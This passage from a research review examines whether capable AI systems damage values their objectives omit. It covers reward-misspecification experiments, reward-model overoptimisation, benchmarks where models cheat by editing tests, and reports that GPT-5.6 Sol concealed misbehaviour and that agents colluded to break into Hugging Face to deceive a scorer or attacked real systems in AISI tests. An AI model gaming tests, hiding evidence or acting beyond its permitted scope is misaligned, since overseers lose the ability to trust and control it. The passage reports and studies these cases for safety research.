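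They also suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and conclude that the total is prohibitive. This seems to overstate the KL factor. A complete record of events may take terabytes, but the KL factor measures only the information about preferences that a designer needs to find a safe outcome. If one outcome in 100 is safe, the KL factor is under 7 bits. It would reach terabytes only if the share of safe outcomes had trillions of zeros after the decimal point. This could be true if every possible string of data counted as an outcome, because nearly all of those strings are noise. But a short rule could then exclude the noise, which the assumption of independent rewards does not allow for.

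### When one outcome is evidence about another

That assumption is false in ordinary life. If people hate the river being nine degrees warmer, they will also hate its being ten degrees warmer, and a single limit of two degrees rules out both. Under Theorem 1, the designer would have to provide information about each temperature separately. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by allowing the designer to sort outcomes into cells that everyone knows in advance. Rewards are the same for all outcomes in a cell and independent between cells. The bound has the same form, except that p_att now refers to the most attainable cell. An agent attains a cell by reaching any outcome in it.

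They argue that this probably doesn't help much. Suppose each policy leads to one certain outcome, and similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, so an agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them. Then a cell is exactly as attainable as any one of its outcomes. If an outcome's attainability is one in a million, so is its cell's, and the bound does not change.

The bound is much smaller under the opposite assumption, that outcomes are attainable independently of one another. If a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, the probability that at least one is attainable is about 63 per cent, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

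For many outcomes that matter to people, the second assumption seems closer to the truth. For example, a grid could run normally for a year in many different ways. Any exact record of meter readings is possible only with a particular pattern of weather and demand, but a capable agent could probably achieve some normal year in nearly every environment. A single cell containing all these normal years is enough to make the bound tiny, because the bound uses the most attainable cell.

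However, this assumes that the proxy can identify a normal year. A safe year and a year in which the agent tampered with the simulator may produce almost identical records. They belong in different cells, and telling them apart is much of the difficulty of writing a safe objective. Theorem 2 assumes the cells are given, so its bound excludes the information needed to draw their boundaries. A small bound therefore gives no assurance of safety, because it leaves out the cases that worry Jenner and Treutlein.

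### Whether human text could supply the bits

Human writing contains a great deal of information about what people like and dislike. Suppose a training set has 10 trillion words of six bytes each, or 60 terabytes. If attainability is one in a million, the requirement is 0.3 megabytes (second row of the table). The training set is about 200 million times that size, so text could easily supply enough bits. At one in a trillion, the requirement is 290 gigabytes (last row), so roughly one bit in every 200 would have to provide new information about preferences. That is a high proportion for text that repeats itself and is mostly about other things. At one in a million trillion, the requirement would be about 290 petabytes, far more than the whole training set.

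The proxy also has to store whatever it learns. A reward model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each occupies 140 gigabytes, so it could not contain 290 gigabytes of information about preferences no matter how much text its designers trained it on.

But text also contains information about the world, which weakens the case for needing so many bits. Marklund and colleagues assume that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what people's preferences reveal. In the toy world, a designer who knew which group would be attainable could ignore the other 999 and would need only 2.33 bits. Real designers know a good deal about the world their systems will operate in, and people write mostly about things that can happen in it, so designers can concentrate on far fewer contingencies than if they knew nothing.

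This knowledge is least useful for outcomes that only a very capable agent could bring about. People have written a lot about power cuts and very little about what a system that understands grids better than any engineer might invent. General principles in the text may extend to those inventions, as a rule against endangering people would. Grace and her critics disagree about whether a learned objective applies such principles correctly to unfamiliar outcomes, and counting bits does not resolve that disagreement. The information must also end up in the model's objective, not only in its knowledge of people.

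The theorem applies only when the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment and the agent then optimises it without restraint. Marklund and colleagues prove separately that a sufficiently constrained agent can do better than V₀ with very little information. They also suggest that an agent could keep learning about preferences as it works by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. In the toy world, the designer would then need to answer questions about one group of outcomes instead of 1,000. This assumes that the agent asks before it acts and that the designer can tell which of those outcomes are safe.

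## Experiments that vary how strongly a system optimises

Researchers can test parts of Russell's argument by giving a system a proxy reward they know is incomplete and keeping a separate score, the true reward, that measures what they want. They then strengthen the optimisation and track both. If the argument applies, the proxy reward should keep rising while the true reward eventually falls, and some omitted variable should change a lot.

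### A car that stops merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran tests of this kind in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on each by reinforcement learning, and scored them by the true reward. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the setting.

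In one of the traffic simulations, cars join a highway from a ramp. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the agent sets the acceleration of a few automated ones. People want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the mean speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with large networks learned to stop their cars before merging. The highway traffic then didn't have to slow down, so mean speed rose, but the passengers in the automated cars were stuck.

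A hypothetical example shows why this scores well. Suppose one of 20 cars on a road is automated. If it merges, all 20 travel at 18 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 20 metres per second, but its passenger loses ten minutes.

| What the automated car does | Mean speed | Mean journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 18 m/s | 50 seconds |
| Stops | 19 m/s | 75 seconds |

One stopped car lowers the mean speed by only a twentieth of the usual speed, however long its passenger waits. The objective leaves out waiting time, and the agent increases it as far as the simulation allows. With these numbers, stopping a car scores better than letting it drive whenever there are more than ten cars on the road.

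The small agents controlled the same cars in the same way, so they could have stopped too, but they did not learn to. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Testing only the smaller agents would have given little warning of this drop. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They measured how often a detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and each detector they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks.

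### What the nine proxies left out

The results varied with the flaw in the proxy:

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
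| COVID-19 | Weight on health too small | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

Of these nine proxies, four include the right things with the wrong weights, and only one of those did harm. The other five leave something out or measure something else, and four of those did harm. This fits Wang and Huang's model, in which an attribute with half its proper weight kept most of its value. But nine cases are very few, and the researchers picked them.

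The agents also did not always push the omitted variable to a limit. In the COVID-19 simulation, the agent could set five levels of social distancing. The larger agent tightened the rules earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did better on its objective, but its policy was less politically acceptable because people faced strict rules before they could see much illness. The problem was the timing of the restrictions, since their average level was far from extreme.

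In the insulin simulation, the larger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by using more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. At those prices, the larger agents' treatment cost more than it saved. Whether this counts as harm depends on the patient, since someone short of money might object to the bill but a patient with good insurance would probably prefer the larger agent.

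Riverraid provides a case with no harmful trade-off. The proxy rewarded an agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, shot less and survived longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. (Some agents instead found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on.)

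Pan and colleagues also varied capability in ways other than network size. Training a Riverraid agent for longer first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. The proxy in that test gave too little weight to smooth movement, a flaw that had done no harm as networks grew. Letting the automated cars make finer adjustments lowered the true reward in traffic, and testing more of the population for infection lowered it slightly in the COVID-19 simulation. The proxy reward stayed roughly level in these two tests. The mechanism Russell described requires an agent to gain on its objective by sacrificing something else, so these two results link capability to harm but do not show that mechanism.

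### Proxies that look good beforehand

Pan and colleagues checked whether the harmful proxies were only weakly related to the true reward by running individual agents 30 times each and comparing the two rewards across the runs. The rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including some where larger agents did harm. However, runs of a single agent provide little evidence about what happens when a different agent takes over.

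*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes a more useful comparison with a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, such as a standard model of human driving. The paper calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. This excludes silly proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimising a reasonable proxy counts as reward hacking if the true reward ends up lower than under the base policy, a test close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's question of whether people end up worse off than they began.

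One set of experiments used traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators, a language model trained on human preferences, and a small illustrative grid world. In every case the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Under human-like driving, for example, higher mean speed goes with shorter journey times, so an engineer might reasonably choose it as a proxy. Optimising the proxy without holding the agent near the base policy broke the correlation and pushed the true reward below its starting level. Among Pan and colleagues' agents, replacing journey time with mean speed was the only case where the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated.

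This supports Stuart Armstrong's view that incomplete instructions usually work only because conditions are ordinary. It is weaker evidence about the effect of capability, because it compares only ordinary behaviour and a fully trained agent, with no agents of intermediate ability. The traffic case also uses a simulator that Pan and colleagues had used, so the studies are not entirely independent.

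### Choosing among thousands of answers

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that has learned from people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system optimises harder against such a model. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

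Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling takes n answers from a language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers that the proxy scores higher. They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence between the original distribution of answers and the optimised one. For best-of-n, this divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000 and about 10 when n is 60,000.

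If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score, measured from its starting level, follows these curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, α represents the gain from optimisation and β the loss that eventually overtakes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. It returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

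With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the best-of-n gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers to choose from, and fall back to zero with about 200 billion. Simple selection therefore needs a huge number of answers to do a lot of damage. Training can go further because each step starts from the result of the last.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models were more robust to optimisation, with β falling smoothly as model size increased. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance.

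The gold model is sometimes a poor substitute for human judgement. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not any gap between the gold model and human judgement, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

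Gao and colleagues' experiment also leaves open which variables went to extremes. They give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might learn that more length is always good, and optimisation would then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. They had seen overlong answers in other experiments with the same prompts. They compare this kind of failure to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and expect it to explain most of the fall in the gold score. But they did not track a particular omitted feature as the optimisation pressure rose. Their curves show that the proxy fails under pressure, and a neglected variable is a plausible cause.

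### Larger language models did not do worse

Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of the language model that writes the answers, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large. Gao and colleagues had thought the larger model might exploit the proxy substantially faster. After equal numbers of training steps, it had moved less far from its starting point. A second comparison with a much larger proxy gave similar results.

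This result counts against a simple rule that more capable systems do more harm with the same flawed objective. It makes sense if ability is distinguished from optimisation pressure. In best-of-n sampling, n determines how strongly answers are selected for their proxy score, and a larger language model only supplies better answers to select from. Gao and colleagues suggest that the larger model may only have been better at imitating the human-written answers it was trained on. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, a larger network learned a new strategy that scored well but left people stuck.

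Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues say they may have missed one. They also note that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fits the results well when GPT-4 judges the answers, although a best-of-n curve fits about equally well. Smaller models, and models that training kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length, so the weaker systems went further in the wrong direction on length.

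### How much feedback buys

If stronger optimisation exposes a proxy's flaws, developers could try to compensate by collecting more human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much this helps in a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels and let each proxy choose from up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. They then recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached across the different numbers of answers.

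This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent and fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels contained noise, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The peak grows slowly in either case. When M rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) rises by only 40 per cent.

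Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit in a simplified model. The gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), the limit stops rising, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Doubling the useful K means squaring pM. If a thousand relevant comparisons support one level of optimisation, twice that level needs about a million.

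That rate is discouraging, but the model assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of any other. In practice, feedback on one answer does carry over to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about the information in an objective has the same weakness. The experiment still supports the slow growth with M. Because the same 4-billion-parameter language model wrote all the answers, the experiment does not test more capable ones.

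### Language models that stop balancing

In all these experiments, the researchers built a procedure that pushes a score upwards, but a language model acting on instructions may not be maximising anything. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, describes a project to check whether runaway optimisation is still a concern for such models. Two of the three give the detailed results in a paper.

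*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple balancing tasks. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the full history, with a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

In one task, the model had to keep two resources near a target of 100 while random changes disturbed them. It earned one point for each unit it consumed, but when a resource was more than 10 away from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of deviation. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled the first few steps sensibly, then began to increase its consumption of the second resource, typically by five units per step. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, and the resource was almost 11,000 above its target. It earned 325 points for consumption at that step and lost more than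 100,000 for the deviation.

In another task, the model could divide up to ten units per step between two running totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, moved through 7 and 3, 8 and 2, and 9 and 1, and then put all ten units into the first total for the rest of the run. On the last step, the model earned about 0.9 points for the harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance. A hint about balance in the instructions improved performance but did not eliminate these failures.

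The outcomes resemble the ones Russell described, but the cause must be different, because the stated objectives left nothing out. The models lost enormous numbers of points on the measures they were given, whereas a system that strongly optimised the total reward would have kept the quantities in balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, including a tendency for models to continue their own recent pattern of answers. This fits well with the steady increases of five and with a harvesting task in which GPT-4o mini cycled through 2, 3 and 4 units. They also suggest that training may have taught models to add objectives together, which can favour putting everything into one of them. But adding up the rewards in these tasks would have favoured balance, so that explanation works only if the models disregarded the penalties.

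Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not vary capability. They released the data from all their runs, but their paper includes only selected excerpts and gives no overall failure rates. Both models mostly succeeded at keeping a single quantity near a target, and some runs of the harder tasks also went well. If stronger models avoid the runaway behaviour throughout their runs, it was a lapse in competence and should become rarer as models improve.

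### Beyond the simulator

The evidence of harm is stronger for optimisation pressure than for capability itself. When systems were optimised against learned reward models, more selection or training eventually lowered the gold score in a regular pattern. Greater capability was harmful when it let an agent exploit a trade-off that raised its reward, as on the highway ramp, but not when the larger network simply flew the plane better. This agrees with Russell's argument, which requires the omitted variable to trade off against something in the objective.

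Pan and colleagues designed their nine proxies to study this kind of failure, so the five that proved harmful are not an estimate of how often real objectives meet that condition. A random sample of the objectives that companies use might give a much higher or lower share.

The simulators also limit how much harm an agent can do. The traffic agent can strand a passenger, but it cannot buy the road, contact the highway authority or stop anyone from ending the simulation. No system could gather resources outside its task, so these experiments don't test the part of Russell's argument that extends the problem from a few variables to nearly everything people value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes most published examples of reward hacking as benign, and its prediction of disaster concerns agents far more competent than these.

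The researchers could also calculate the true reward, which people who deploy real systems cannot do. They knew the car on the ramp was a failure because they had recorded its journey time. Officials who measured only average speed would have concluded that traffic had improved.

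## Whether language-model agents behave like the agents in the argument

Most of those experiments used systems produced by procedures designed to increase a score. Many AI products of 2025 and 2026 are instead language-model agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps and can use tools such as a command line or a web browser. Users instruct them in ordinary language rather than giving them a function to maximise, and any objective they have comes from training. Russell's argument applies to these agents only to the extent that they rank outcomes in a stable way and keep looking for better ones.

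### Pushing towards a goal without maximising

Expected-utility maximisation means always choosing the action with the highest average score, given one's beliefs about the world. Rohin Shah wrote in reply to a comment on the Alignment Newsletter that this is "not a great choice" as a model of what AI systems will be like by default. He still worries about a system that optimises against its users.

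Grace argues that no physical system can be a true maximiser, because the calculation is too large. She uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without maximising, and imagines a range of them. The range starts with an ordinary thermostat, followed by a system that also controls the windows. Near the other end is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. She suspects many useful systems could stay near the thermostat end. For example, a robot made of a huge number of fixed reflexes might tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to do it.

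A pseudo-agent can still damage an omitted variable. If schedules with little rest scored well in training, a reflexive version of the delivery program would keep producing them, but it would not try to rewrite the drivers' contracts. So without maximisation, the damage would mostly be limited to a few variables near the task instead of spreading to nearly everything people value. Grace argues that an agent gathers resources only if it cares about outcomes far enough in the future for those resources to help. Someone who wants to win a timed chess game, for example, has no reason to start investing.

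Grace thinks buyers want a system that can work out a strategy for itself, but may prefer one that falls well short of maximising if maximisers cause expensive side effects. She adds that buyers would probably still choose more goal-directedness than is good for society, since some side effects affect other people.

An agent with inconsistent preferences has an incentive to repair them, which is another reason to expect maximisers. Grace replies that repairs can fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still run in a circle. She guesses that such failures are rarer than successful repairs, but doesn't know.

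### The hot-mess hypothesis

In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, meaning that a single fixed goal explains less of their behaviour. He pointed out that people are the cleverest animals, yet they constantly undermine their own plans.

To test this, Sohl-Dickstein asked acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked them by intelligence and six by coherence. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so it is unclear what the coherence rankings measured. He called the results suggestive, and noted that a clever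 creature's actions may look incoherent only because people don't understand them. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

An agent can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability that serves a consistent aim. If capability rises tenfold while the fraction falls from a half to a fifth, the agent becomes four times as effective.

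### Splitting errors into systematic and random parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the hypothesis into something they could measure in language models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. In most tests, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. They call variance divided by total error the error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all the error comes from scatter. (For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula based on KL divergence.)

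As an added illustration, suppose the right amount of rest for a driver is eight hours, and four planning programs each draw up four schedules:

| Hours of rest in the four schedules | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 64 | 0 | 0% |
| 2, 5, 11, 14 | 0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| 6, 8, 6, 8 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 7.9, 8.1, 7.9, 8.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |

The program in the top row behaves as Russell described. The one in the second row is a hot mess.

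Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included software repairs and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question, so they also compared answers to the same question. Answers longer than the median were more incoherent than shorter ones but about as accurate.

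Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate each step of a procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

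Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong critique, objects that incoherence fell or stayed the same as models got larger in most of the experiments. It also objects that the ratio counts a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias as highly incoherent, like the program in the bottom row of the table, even though such a model could pursue a goal very effectively. Someone from the research team replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that some of the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models being tested.

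Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation of their study for Russell's argument. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. Omitted variables create the second gap. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful gap of this kind, because each question had a right answer and the score rewarded it. They worry that where a training objective is badly specified, this gap would come to dominate the error as models improve. The study is therefore evidence about how steadily language models pursue an objective, but not about what happens when the objective leaves something out. In the software task, for example, an agent that passed the tests without fixing the bug would have counted as making no error.

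Randomness in an agent's attempts also does little to protect an omitted variable if something selects among the results. Suppose an agent attempts a task nearly at random, and one attempt in 50 passes the tests by cheating while none passes honestly. If the agent can check each result and stop when one passes, it ends up with a cheating solution 18 per cent of the time when allowed ten attempts and 87 per cent of the time when allowed a hundred. This is the same kind of selection as the best-of-n sampling that Gao and colleagues studied, and it doesn't require any single attempt to be coherent.

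### Three explanations for a broken rule

When an agent breaks a rule to get a better result, training may have left it with a drive for the score and little or no weight on anything the score ignores. That is the case Russell's argument describes. But the agent may also have misread its instructions, or acted incoherently with no stable aim at all. The explanations predict different things:

| What investigators can check | Drive for the score | Misread instruction | Incoherence |
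|---|---|---|---|
| Does a clearer rule stop the behaviour? | Only partly | Mostly | Hardly |
| Does the behaviour help the score? | Yes | Not necessarily | Rarely |
| What does the agent's reasoning show? | It knows the rule | It thinks the action is allowed | No steady purpose |

These checks are imperfect. An agent pursuing a high score may obey a clear rule because it predicts that the grader will enforce it. An agent can also give some weight to its instructions but more to its score, so clearer wording would reduce the problem without removing it.

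### Tests that only cheating can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passes has broken them. The test score omits one variable, whether the agent follows the description, and the agent can raise the score only by sacrificing that variable.

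GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the larger software repairs in which a single test had been made wrong, but on only 2.9 per cent of the short programming problems with the same kind of change. In the other version of the tasks, each altered test contradicts an original one. Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions for these:

| Tasks with contradictory tests | Instructions | How often GPT-5 cheated |
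|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Loose | 92% |
| Short problems | Strict: stop and explain any faulty test | 1% |
| Software repairs | Loose | 66% |
| Software repairs | Strict | 54% |
| Software repairs | Strict, with a way to end the task and call for a person | 9% |

On the short problems, the strict instructions stopped nearly all of GPT-5's cheating, which suggests that it had mostly misjudged what the user wanted. OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33 per cent of these problems under the same instructions. On the software repairs, the strict instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating much less. Misreading the user is a poor explanation for that remaining cheating, because the model had just been told to stop when a test is wrong.

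The effect of letting the agent call for a person also fits badly with a fixed drive to pass tests, because an agent with that drive would ignore the option. In the standard set-up, an agent that failed a test got a message saying so and had to try again. It may have taken these messages as a demand to pass, or training may have taught it to end a task in some accepted way, such as calling for a person. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

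Incoherence explains little of this behavior, because random mistakes rarely pass a test that contradicts the description, and the models' solutions were often inventive. OpenAI's models used a variety of methods, while the Claude models mostly edited the tests, even though the instructions forbade it.

More capable models generally cheated more, but within the Claude family, the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Greater capability makes more cheats available to an agent, but training affects whether it uses them, so a comparison between two released models mixes the two effects.

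### GPT-5.6 Sol and the measurement of long tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not get a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated too much. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

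METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out (95 per cent interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The last estimate is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks.

METR also mentions that excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. The agents departed from the rules consistently and in ways that helped their scores, whereas Hägele and colleagues' results would predict the most scatter on long tasks. A repeated misunderstanding could still explain this, and METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate of cheating.

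Concealment is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, since an agent that believes its action is allowed has little reason to hide it. METR saw signs that Sol concealed misbehaviour. Incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

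### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

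The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must attack a test program through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be attacked that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them, many with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

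The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the exercises. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on that check, so the answers alone would have passed.

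The impossible tasks created the trade-off. An agent that can solve its exercise honestly gains nothing from attacking another company, just as the delivery program has no reason to cut rest when a depot has few parcels. When the agents had no honest way to pass, even a small chance of learning about the scorer was worth more to them than Hugging Face's security. They could also do more by working together, and METR thinks a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of what they did.

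The agents understood their original instructions, which made clear that only the specified weakness counted, and they discussed this limit at length. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. But once they were exchanging messages, they gave each other assignments, which some may have treated as new instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

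Random error also doesn't explain hundreds of agents working for days on connected plans. They sometimes duplicated work, quarreled and crashed their own systems, but most of their joint effort before the attack went into getting a pass from the scorer.

Most of this behaviour is consistent with agents pursuing their own scores. The important exception is that some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters often approached agents that had little budget left, or pointed out that an agent had already spoiled its own chances. Such an agent, if it cared only about its own score, would have had little reason to refuse but also no reason to help. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers". The agents seem to have been pursuing something like passing scores for the whole group, rather than each maximising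 only its own.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* describes one agent that refused to take part in the attack because it judged the activity malicious. But of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. METR's records cover only agents that found the message board, which leaves out most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent with an impossible task would behave this way.

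About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI withheld some details of the research model's training, and the investigation did not cover what caused the behaviour. METR had to rely on copies of Sol to read most of the records, and found that these copies often accepted an agent's own account of its actions.

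### Out-of-scope actions in British government tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar problem later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a routine test of hacking ability took sustained action against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took a few.

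A misread instruction is more plausible here. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated networks to attack and listed several systems as off limits. AISI intended everything else outside the simulation to be off limits too, but an agent might have taken the list to be complete. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and AISI had switched off their safety filters.

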